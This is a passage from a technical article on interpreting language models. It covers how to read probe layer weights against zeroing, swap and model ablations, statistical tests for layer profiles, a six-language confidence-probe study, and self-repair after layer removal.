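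The gap for a window is not the sum of the gaps for its layers. In the three-layer example, removing both copies had an effect of 0.183, while the separate effects added up to 0.047. Zhang and Nanda made this comparison in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restored the original outputs of the multi-layer perceptrons in some of the layers. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak. The peak from restoring a whole window was higher than the peak from adding up the separate effects, by a factor of 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten.

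Zhang and Nanda suggest that a restored window may block corrupted information from passing through, or that its layers may perform a computation together. Neither can happen in a probe, because changing one layer's score doesn't change the others. The excess there comes from redundancy and from the curved relation between the pooled score and the metric. In both settings, a window's gap is evidence about the group but gives little evidence about its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single effects are small.

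Single-layer gaps are worth reporting next to gaps for windows of three and five layers. A peak's location is more trustworthy if it stays in the same place as the window narrows. Any comparison between the gaps and the layer weights should sum the weights over the same windows.

### Seeds, swap draws and test examples

A measured gap has up to three sources of random error. Retraining the probe with another seed changes its weights. A new permutation changes the swap gap. A different sample of test examples changes every gap.

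Averaging over many permutations, as described above, makes the permutation error negligible. One then reports the mean and standard deviation of the gap over seeds. Kyriakou and colleagues use ten seeds. The standard deviation describes how much the gap varies between individual probes, while the standard error of the mean over ten seeds is about a third as large.

A paired bootstrap measures the error from the test examples:

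1. Draw a sample of test examples with replacement, as large as the test set.
2. Compute the metric for the intact and the changed probe on this same sample, and subtract.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Pairing matters because the two probes tend to do badly on the same examples. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.012 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.98. The standard error of the gap is then 0.0024. Treating the two values as independent would give 0.017, which is too large to detect a gap of 0.006. If the test set contains several versions of the same question, such as translations, one should draw whole questions instead of single examples.

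With 32 layers, one or two of these intervals will typically exclude zero by chance even if no layer matters. It therefore helps to compare each gap with the mean gap over all layers, which is the expected effect of removing a random layer. For a window, the matching baseline is the mean gap over all windows of the same width. Random groups of scattered layers are a useful second control, provided they have about the same total weight as the window. Their gaps tend to be smaller because the layers next to each removed layer are still there. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) applies the same principle to directions in the hidden state, with random sets of equal size as the control.

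### A null distribution for Spearman's rho

The usual p-value for Spearman's rho treats every layer as an independent observation. But neighbouring layers have similar weights and gaps, so 32 layers provide much less evidence than 32 independent observations, and the p-value is too small.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review several corrections. The simplest dates from 1935 and replaces the number of points $n$ with

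$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-r_x r_y}{1+r_x r_y},$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the correlations between neighbouring values in the two profiles. It assumes that the correlation decays geometrically with distance, and it concerns the ordinary correlation coefficient, so for rho it is only a rough guide. If both correlations are 0.8, 32 layers count as about 7. A rho of 0.5 then has a p-value of about 0.25, where the usual calculation gives 0.004.

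This error can be large in real data. Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with 114 regions in another person's, where any relation would be accidental. The standard test should have flagged about 5% of the regions, but it flagged about 35%. Sliding windows create the same problem because neighbouring windows share layers. Even if all layers were independent, using windows of three for both profiles would make the 30 windows count as about 15 independent points.

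A better null distribution keeps the smoothness of both profiles and breaks only their alignment. One shifts the gap profile along the depth by $s$ layers, moves the values that run off the end back to the start, and recomputes rho. Doing this for every possible shift gives

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shifts } s\ge 1 \text{ with } \rho_s\ge\rho_0}{L},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the value without a shift. (This is the one-sided form of a test in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), a paper on time series.)

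If the weights and gaps of eight layers both have the ranks 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2, rho is 1 and the usual one-sided p-value is 1 in 40,320. But shifting one profile by a single layer still gives a rho of 0.69, because any two smooth, single-peaked profiles that nearly overlap are highly correlated. No other alignment gives a rho of 1, so the shift test gives $p=1/8$. That is a more reasonable measure of the evidence, which is only that both profiles peak at the same one of eight positions.

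This test also has weaknesses. With 32 layers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Wrapping also puts the last layer next to the first, although the two are usually very different. *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) found that such wrapping makes the test reject the null hypothesis too often. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) adds that small shifts leave the series partly aligned, so a short series provides too few independent comparisons.

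Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids wrapping by cutting $N$ points from each end and shifting within the remaining space. The smallest p-value the test can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, so reaching 0.05 requires $N=19$. That means cutting 38 points, more than a 32-layer model has. The test also requires one of the series to be stationary, with the same statistical behaviour along its whole length. A profile that always rises in the middle layers does not meet this condition.

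With several probes, one can avoid shifting. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, note that with several independent systems, one can compare the correlations within each system to those between systems. Here, this means training a probe for each of several properties on the same model, then correlating each probe's weights with its own gaps and with the other probes' gaps. If the matched correlations are no higher than the mismatched ones, the agreement may only reflect a depth profile that all the probes share. Six properties allow 720 pairings, so the p-value can be as low as 1/720. The gaps should come from equal-weight probes, because the correlation built into ordinary gaps would raise only the matched values.

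### When several layers tie

Papers often name the single layer with the highest score or the largest gap. If several layers are equally good, which one they name depends on chance. Suppose five layers all have a true AUROC of 0.800, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.005. Each layer will then come first in a fifth of repeated experiments, with an average winning score of 0.806, so the result overstates both how much the layer differs from the others and how well it performs. The problem is worst when probes reach perfect accuracy, as in some of the state-tracking models that Jiang studied, because the choice of layer then depends only on the rule for breaking ties.

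The paired bootstrap gives a more stable answer. In each resample, one records which layer comes first and how far the others are behind it, and can then report every layer whose difference from the leader has an interval that includes zero. A finding that layers 14 to 18 are indistinguishable at the top is likely to hold with another seed or test set, even if layer 16 is no longer the best.

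## A published test: a confidence probe across six languages

*Shared Doubt*, which Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov published in May 2026, is the most direct comparison so far of learned layer weights with ablation. They tested whether a probe trained to detect a model's wrong answers in one language also works in languages it wasn't trained on. They then used the learned layer weights, zeroing and swapping to find which layers the probe depends on.

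### Questions, labels and training

The two language models were Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, with 36. Both answered short questions in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The questions came from two collections with parallel translations. Kyriakou and colleagues kept 5,237 questions from MKQA whose answer is a date, a number, a name or a short phrase that does not change over time. They also kept 4,215 questions from Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, that can be answered without seeing the options.

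GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it correct or incorrect, though a smaller version did this for part of the data. Two native speakers per language checked a sample of 50 answers. When the two agreed, the model's labels matched theirs 90% of the time. The Japanese labels are less reliable, because the model labelled as correct only 62% of the answers that the Japanese speakers considered correct.

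Two models, two question sets and two token positions (the last token of the question or of the answer) give eight configurations. The main training language was French. Kyriakou and colleagues used 70% of the questions for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing.

The test follows much of the training recipe above. The researchers rescaled every coordinate of every layer by its mean and standard deviation over the French training set, which removes most of the scale problem. All layer weights started equal. Training ran for 60 to 210 passes through the data at learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.002. At those rates, Adam could have made one layer weight ten times as large as another within the first three passes, so short training would not explain weights that stayed nearly equal.

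### Transfer to unseen languages

The table gives the AUROC of the probes trained on French. The last two columns cover the other five languages.

| Model and questions | Token | French | Mean, unseen | Range, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Question | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64–0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B, Global-MMLU | Question | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64–0.73 |
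| Qwen3 8B, Global-MMLU | Answer | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Question | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Answer | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU | Question | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU | Answer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72–0.78 |

The probe transfers well in most cases, and it discriminates better at the answer token than at the question token. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that the hidden states at the question token reflect how difficult the question is, while those at the answer token also reflect the answer the model gave.

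The French-trained probe did worst with Qwen on the Japanese MKQA questions, where its AUROC at the answer token was only 0.64. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87 on the same questions, so the hidden states held information that the French probe missed. Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination falls roughly with linguistic distance from the training language. Distance can't fully explain the Japanese result, though, because a probe trained on English reached 0.78.

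Calibration transferred less predictably. On the Spanish MKQA questions, the French probe for Llama ranked answers almost as well as a probe trained on Spanish, with an AUROC of 0.77 at the answer token compared with 0.81. But its probabilities were badly wrong, with an ECE of 0.54 compared with 0.12 for the Spanish probe.

A much simpler method, which needs no training, discriminates about as well as the probe. It uses the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer, adjusted for length, and had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.82 across all languages. It was usually much worse calibrated than the probe, so the probe is useful in practice mainly for its calibration, where the evidence about layers is weakest.

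### The learned weights

The learned weights were fairly close to equal across layers at the question token. At the answer token, the probe gave less weight to early layers and more to middle ones on both question sets.

Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes on each of the other five languages and compared the resulting weights. A layer's weight varied less across training languages than across random seeds, with a standard deviation 0.49 to 0.84 times as large. Spearman's rho between the weights from two training languages averaged 0.69, with a minimum of 0.25.

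When only the seed changes, a typical layer's weight has a standard deviation of 0.008 to 0.012, which is a quarter to two fifths of the average weight (0.031 in Llama and 0.028 in Qwen). Part of this variation probably comes from the starting values. The probe began with a random $v$ whose 4,096 numbers each had a standard deviation of 1, so the initial layer scores were random numbers with a typical size of $\sqrt{4096}=64$, and the earliest updates to the layer weights depended on them. Starting $v$ at zero would avoid this, and a linear probe can easily learn from there.

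Because the ratios are below 1, nobody could tell two training languages apart from a plot of one seed each. But the ratios don't show that the training language makes no difference to the weights. If each language's weights are an average over ten seeds, as the comparison suggests, seed noise alone would produce a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. All four ratios are higher than that, so the languages probably do differ somewhat.

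### What zeroing and swapping found

Kyriakou and colleagues zeroed and swapped windows of three neighbouring layers in the French probes and averaged the gaps over ten seeds. They measured discrimination with AUROC and AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve), and calibration with the Brier score and ECE. Precision is the share of answers scored above a threshold that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that score above it.

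Removing middle layers made the probe worse, and it hurt discrimination about as much in French as in the unseen languages. Only removing later layers improved the probe, and only in some cases.

The layer weights were correlated with the gaps in both French and the unseen languages. The correlation was less consistent for the Brier score and ECE than for AUROC and AUPR. Some of this correlation comes from the way both ablations work, since early layers at the answer token would have small gaps partly because they have small weights. The correlation alone therefore can't show that the weights identify the useful layers.

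The error bars on the gaps show one standard deviation over seeds, so they exclude uncertainty from the choice of test questions. With about 780 MKQA test questions, of which Qwen answered roughly a sixth correctly, an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.02. Pairing the comparisons by question reduces the error of the gap considerably, but the remaining error is common to all ten seeds. The broad difference between middle and late layers is more trustworthy than the exact position of any peak.

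**Late layers and transfer.** Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that removing late layers can help because the probe has learned something specific to French there. This is plausible. Some improvements were to be expected at one layer or another, so the informative part of the result is that they fell on late layers. Raising every layer's weight by the same percentage leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the effects of making that small change to each layer separately must cancel out. If removing middle layers lowers the AUROC through such first-order effects, removing some other layers must raise it. Training has already adjusted the weights to make these effects small in French, but not in Japanese or Polish, so both losses and improvements can appear in those languages.

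In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems translated into 21 languages. Probes on deep layers were accurate in the language they were trained on but transferred less well to others. Probes on shallow layers were less accurate in their own language but transferred better. This independently supports the idea that late layers hold more language-specific information. It does not single out the middle layers, and a problem's difficulty is different from whether a particular answer is correct.

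Removing middle layers worsened ECE more in the unseen languages than in French, probably because of how the hidden states were rescaled. Every coordinate has a mean of zero over the French training set, so every layer's average score there is also zero, and zeroing a layer cannot shift the average logit. In Spanish or Japanese, the average hidden state is different, so the layer averages may not be zero. When they aren't, zeroing a layer shifts the logits, which changes calibration but not discrimination. Swapping causes no such shift, so much larger ECE gaps in the unseen languages under zeroing than under swapping would point to the shift as the cause.

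The loss function also biases the probe's probabilities upward, because Kyriakou and colleagues gave correct answers, which were in the minority, extra weight in training. A weight of $w_+$ raises the logit that minimizes the loss by $\ln w_+$. With a weight of 2, for example, an answer with a true 20% chance of being correct would get a probability of 33%. An ablation that lowers the logits can therefore improve ECE. Without target-language labels for refitting a temperature and bias, the AUROC and AUPR gaps are the better guide to which layers matter.

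### The equal-weight control

The equal-weight probes performed about as well as the probes with learned weights, sometimes slightly better or worse. Kyriakou and colleagues give two reasons. Neighbouring layers hold much the same information, so an average preserves it whatever the weights are. The read-out also has 4,096 parameters to find useful features in that average.

The close match between the two probes' AUROC and AUPR gaps (rho of at least 0.92) is the reason for attributing the profile to the representations. The four question-token configurations, half of the total, are a weak test of that conclusion. Their learned weights were already nearly equal, so fixing them at equal values changed the probe very little and the gaps were bound to be similar. The answer-token configurations are a stronger test because their learned weights are larger for the middle layers, and making the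 weights equal still left the profile almost unchanged.

When all layers are weighted equally, each window of three has the same share of the weight, 9.4% in Llama and 8.3% in Qwen. Zeroing a window of this size lowers the AUROC noticeably only if the window supplies a larger share of the pooled score's signal than of its noise. If the AUROC drops most for the middle windows, the middle layers therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than the pool as a whole, at least along the direction the probe has learned.

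The control even allows a partial correction for the correlation built into the ablations. Let $\rho_{wg}$ be the correlation between the learned weights and the learned probe's own gaps, and $\rho_{ge}$ the correlation between those gaps and the gaps of the equal-weight probe. The correlation between the learned weights and the equal-weight gaps must then satisfy

$$\rho_{we}\;\ge\;\rho_{wg}\,\rho_{ge}-\sqrt{(1-\rho_{wg}^2)(1-\rho_{ge}^2)} .$$

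This holds for any three rankings of the same windows. With $\rho_{ge}=0.92$, the right-hand side is positive whenever $\rho_{wg}$ is above 0.39. If $\rho_{wg}$ is 0.7, for example, $\rho_{we}$ must be at least 0.36. Multiplying by the weight cannot produce this remaining correlation, so a strong correlation between weights and gaps in this experiment would be partly real, in that the learned weights do tend to be higher where the useful layers are. However, this evidence is limited because the profiles are smooth.

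The control shows only that the learned weights did not create the profile, because the two probes have so much else in common. A stricter control would fix the weights at very unequal values, for instance with most of the weight on late layers, and retrain the read-out. If the gap per unit of weight still peaked in the middle layers, that would be much stronger evidence that the profile reflects a property of the hidden states.

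Kyriakou and colleagues also expect more robust methods to rely on specific layers. The equal-weight control offers little support for this, since a plain average of all layers did about as well. The improvements from removing late layers support it better, but those layers would have to be chosen on one set of languages and the benefit confirmed on others.

### How far another multilingual study agrees

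Kyriakou and colleagues cite *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that the middle layers are best for estimating confidence across languages. Both studies use Llama 3.1 8B, but they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues used the model's output head instead of training a probe on the hidden states. The output head is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and they applied it to the hidden state of each layer. A layer's confidence was the probability it gave to the complete model's final answer. They computed ECE for each layer by comparing this confidence with whether the final answer was correct.

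On a version of MMLU in 15 languages, English calibration improved steadily with depth and was best at the last layer. For many of the other languages, ECE was lowest before the end, from layer 24 onward in Llama and from layer 26 in Aya, a multilingual model that also has 32 layers. Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer on one set of questions and tested it on another:

| Model | ECE, last layer | ECE, best layer | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, best layer |
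|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 14.3% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Aya | 24.4% | 17.6% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Llama improved on both metrics, while Aya improved only in calibration. The same general pattern appeared in eight model families and in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

These results agree with *Shared Doubt* that the last layer is not the best source of confidence outside English, but they do not show that the middle layers are the best source. Layers 24 to 31 of a 32-layer model are in its last quarter, which may include some of the late layers whose removal improved the probe's transfer. The method also favours late layers, because the output head was trained to read only the last hidden state. A middle layer may hold the same information in a form that a trained probe can read but this head can't.

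Choosing layers by ECE is also a problem because a layer can have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Llama solved only 18% of the mathematics word problems in Bengali, so a layer could reach an ECE near zero on them by giving every answer a confidence of 18%. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and found an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. Their AUROC results for Llama are better evidence that earlier layers hold useful information about correctness.

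### Questions the experiment leaves open

*Shared Doubt* does not report retraining the probe with layers removed, so it is unknown whether a probe needs the middle layers or could learn to do without them. The success of the equal-weight probe suggests that the signal is available in many layers, so retraining without a window of three layers would probably show little. It would be more informative to remove the whole middle third, retrain with the same ten seeds, and compare the result with probes that lack the first or last third.

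Both models have about 8 billion parameters. Kyriakou and colleagues expect the approach to extend to larger models but did not test this. The 70-billion-parameter result from Zhou and colleagues concerns the output head, so it doesn't show whether the approach extends. The six languages are mostly European and well represented in training data, and the answers are at most a few words long. A long answer has no obvious single token at which to read its correctness, and the useful layers might differ from one position to another.

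The language models themselves stayed intact, so the gaps do not show whether the models use the same information when they answer. Testing that requires removing layers from the running model. This also changes its answers, so every answer would need a new correctness label before measuring the probe again.

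## Removing a layer from the model itself

Model ablation changes the input to every layer after the removed one. It can therefore test both whether the model needs that layer for its own task and whether the information the probe reads depends on what the layer computes.

### From the missing layer to the probe

Suppose one replaces layer $\ell$'s output $u_\ell$ with some vector $a$, and the outputs of the later layers change from $u_k$ to $u'_k$ as a result. With $C_k$ for the share of layer $k$'s output in the pooled state, as before, the pooled score changes by

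$$Z'-Z=C_\ell\,v\cdot(a-u_\ell)+\sum_{k>\ell}C_k\,v\cdot(u'_k-u_k).$$

The first term is the loss of the layer's own output. The second is the change in what the later layers add. (The formula is exact only if the probe does not rescale the hidden states.)

The layer weight $\alpha_\ell$ is only one term in the sum $C_\ell$, so it is a poor guide to the effect of removing the layer. In the earlier example of a probe with weight only on layers 5, 12 and 20, layer 3 has a zeroing gap of zero, but removing it from the model takes its whole output out of the pooled state. Removing layer 25 may ruin the model's answers, but on a fixed text it cannot affect this probe, which reads nothing above layer 20.

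The procedure is the same for every kind of replacement:

1. Run the intact model on the test set and compute the metric for its answers and for the probe.
2. Run the model again with $a$ in place of $u_\ell$ and let all later layers recompute.
3. Score the new answers, which gives the model's gap.
4. Apply the finished probe to the new hidden states and score it, which gives the probe's gap.

If the probe predicts whether answers are correct, feeding the original answers to the ablated model avoids having to grade new ones. The old labels still apply, but the probe then scores text that the ablated model might not have generated.

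The probe's gap is ambiguous in a second way. An already trained probe may fail because the information is gone, or because the hidden states have shifted away from those it was trained on. Retraining the probe on the ablated model's hidden states distinguishes these two cases.

### What to put in the layer's place

In a residual stream, skipping a layer is the same as replacing its output $u_\ell$ with zeros, since both give $h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}$. Setting the hidden state $h_\ell$ to zero is much more drastic, because it also deletes what all the earlier layers added. The other replacements in the table also apply to $u_\ell$ rather than $h_\ell$.

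| Replacement | What it removes | What it confounds with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (skipping the layer) | The layer's average output and its response to this input | Damage from missing an average that later layers rely on, and from a smaller residual stream |
| Mean over a reference set | The response to this input | Damage from a vector that perhaps no real input produces |
| Output from another, random input | The response to this input | Damage from false information about the input, which varies from draw to draw |
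| Output from a matched input that differs only in the relevant detail | The response to that detail | Information that the two inputs share, which stays in place |
| Constant that minimises the loss | The response to this input | Less damage than the other constants, but the constant has to be fitted for each layer and task |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. The first two rows follow this distinction. Replacing the output with zeros removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

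A small example shows how zero can be worse than neutral. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons whose activation differs between true statements and matched false ones. They place any replacement value $v$ on a scale they call the dose,

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original one. A dose of 1 is the original value, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the value from the partner statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2. The signal has not just disappeared, since the neuron now points to "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement.

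Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input. To keep spoofing small, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } \mathcal L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with $a$ in place of the component's output, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

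No replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller average loss than $a^*$. A random replacement's average loss is an average over the constants it might draw, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Zeros, the mean and random outputs delete as much information about the input as $a^*$ does, so any loss they cause beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons of GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" sentences. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the gap with zeros, 33.0% of the gap with the mean and 17.7% of the gap with random outputs, so most of the gap measured by the usual methods came from damage done by the replacement. The optimal gaps agreed best with those from matched inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zeros. The results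 cover one old model, one type of sentence and components smaller than a layer. Even the best constant may distort the computation in later layers a little, so the optimal gap is still an upper limit on the effect of deletion.

The choice of replacement matters less when the loss is large and specific to the components removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Performance fell by about 41% with zeros and 36% with means, a difference within the margin of error. Disabling five random heads lowered performance by about 6%.

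The choice of replacement matters most when one replaces many components at once. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of components and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were outputs from other inputs. Zeros looked better because they also deleted the components that push against the predicted word, which is unrelated to the components that were kept.

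**A control for size.** The location and size of a disturbance may also matter more than its content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested this on image classifiers. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar x$ adds the vector $\bar x-x$ to the residual stream. As a control, they shuffled the entries of this vector before adding it, which keeps its length and location but makes it unrelated to what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy lost with the real vector minus the accuracy lost with the shuffled one.

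In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with Mamba blocks, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. Using the shuffled vectors lowered it by nearly the same amount, and the 90% interval for the average content effect ran from −0.04 to 0.02 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect content. Without such a control, a gap may show only that the model is fragile at that depth. Adding the control to a language model experiment takes only a few more runs per layer.

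### Direct and total effect

Even a perfect replacement leaves another question, which is whether to count the reactions of the later layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two parts using the logit of the word that the intact model considers most likely. The total effect is the change in this logit when all later layers recompute. With the sign reversed, it is the gap that model ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when the later layers' outputs stay at their original values:

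$$\text{direct effect}=\frac{w\cdot(a-u_\ell)}{r}.$$

Here $w$ is the output head's vector for the word, and $r$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, also held at its original value.

Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the logit. Replacing its output with zeros has a direct effect of −1.0. If the later layers then add 0.7 more than before, they make up for 70% of the loss, and the total effect is −0.3.

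In July 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the total effect was the smaller of the two, although one would expect it to be larger because removing a layer can also break the layers that depend on it. They tested Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced one layer's attention or multi-layer perceptron output at a time with its output on 15 other prompts.

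For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, and the two correlated poorly except in late layers. The correlation was poor in early layers because they affect the answer almost entirely through later ones, which gives them large total effects but hardly any direct effect. In middle layers, it was poor because later layers compensate for the one removed. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

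The later multi-layer perceptrons also changed their output. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the most likely word, and removing an attention layer that promoted the word made them lower it less. Together, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes.

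Because of the Hydra effect, a small gap is weak evidence that a layer does little in the intact model. But compensation was incomplete on average, so the gaps still carry some information.

### What later work says about self-repair

The 2023 study tested one model on one kind of prompt and removed whole attention or perceptron layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect with single attention heads, using ordinary text and several families of models. The two researchers found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one word and more than all of it on another.

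Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. Replacing the head's output with zeros shrinks the stream most reliably. For one head in a small model, zeros shrank the stream on all of the words the head helped most, while outputs from other text shrank it on 91% of them. They therefore advise against using zeros, or else recommend holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

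Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda nevertheless concluded that self-repair as a whole probably has no single explanation.

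Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that the second mechanism is the general one. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and varied the dose on the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. If later components switched on only after damage, their contribution would stay flat and then rise at some point. Instead it changed along a straight line:

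$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Here $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the correct verdict and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A negative slope means the component opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal fades. In Gemma, for example, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers reduced and then inverted the signal.

Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two other doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The uneven repair that Rushing and Nanda observed may therefore come partly from their randomly drawn replacement outputs, since each draw gives a different dose.

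This is good evidence that much self-repair comes from existing connections rather than a special response to damage. But the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose effect on the output vocabulary was easy to interpret. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1.

To find which components act as backups, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. For the "Mary and John" sentences, this ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based on the intact model alone. The AUROC fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, even though removing them did similar damage, so the result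 depends on which heads are missing. To look for backup layers, one can remove a layer, recompute the gaps for all the others and see which grew.

### Ablating a probe and its model together

In *SCIURus* (NAACL 2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues tested both the model and a probe after the same ablations. The probe estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. To train it, they had the model answer each question 32 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. The probe reads only the last layer, at the last token of the question, so it has no layer weights.

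They set the output of one attention module or multi-layer perceptron at a time to zero, let the model answer again, and compared the fall in accuracy with the change in the probe's average output. Eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and five question sets gave 38 usable combinations. If the model and the probe depend on the same components, the two changes should be about equal:

$$\text{fall in accuracy}\approx|\text{change in the probe's average output}|.$$

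In 36 of the 38 cases, this prediction fitted better than it did with the layers shuffled. Teplica and colleagues report a median $R^2$ of 0.33, although the 38 values in their appendix have a median of about 0.5. The highest $R^2$ was 0.93, for Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. They conclude that a model's answers and its uncertainty come largely from the same parts of the network.

In six cases $R^2$ was negative, so the prediction did worse than assuming the same accuracy after every ablation. The lowest values, around −0.8, came from the two versions of Llama 2 13B on one question set. These cases still passed the shuffling test, which requires only that the actual layers fit better than shuffled ones. The test can therefore detect that the two profiles are related even when the probe's change is a poor measure of the damage to the model.

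The probe and the model sometimes responded differently to the same change. Some ablations that severely damaged the model made the probe more confident, which is why the prediction uses the absolute change. In a second experiment, Teplica and colleagues erased the subject of a question from the input and then restored hidden states one location at a time. Restoring a location usually affected the probe more than the model. When the answer appeared in the question, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the token "Google" made the probe more confident but the correct answer less likely. When the model was confidently wrong, the probe sometimes responded to the information behind the wrong answer.

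The overall agreement is weaker evidence for shared machinery than it seems. Zeroing an early perceptron can leave a model unable to write coherent text, as Teplica and colleagues acknowledge. Such general damage will lower accuracy and disturb any probe on the last layer, whatever the probe predicts. A probe for an unrelated property would be a useful control. If its output also changed after the same ablations, the agreement would be little evidence about uncertainty in particular. A narrower method is to delete only the probed property from the hidden states and keep the rest of the layer's output.

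### Critical layers before and after post-training

Model ablation can also show whether further training changes which layers a model needs. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by setting all their weights to zero. They tested four versions of each model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

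Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy most on two sets of mathematics problems. Each removal lowered performance by 60 to 80% from its original level. The same layers were the most important in all four versions and at every level of difficulty. On trivia questions, no layer was as critical, and the largest falls were between 10 and 30%.

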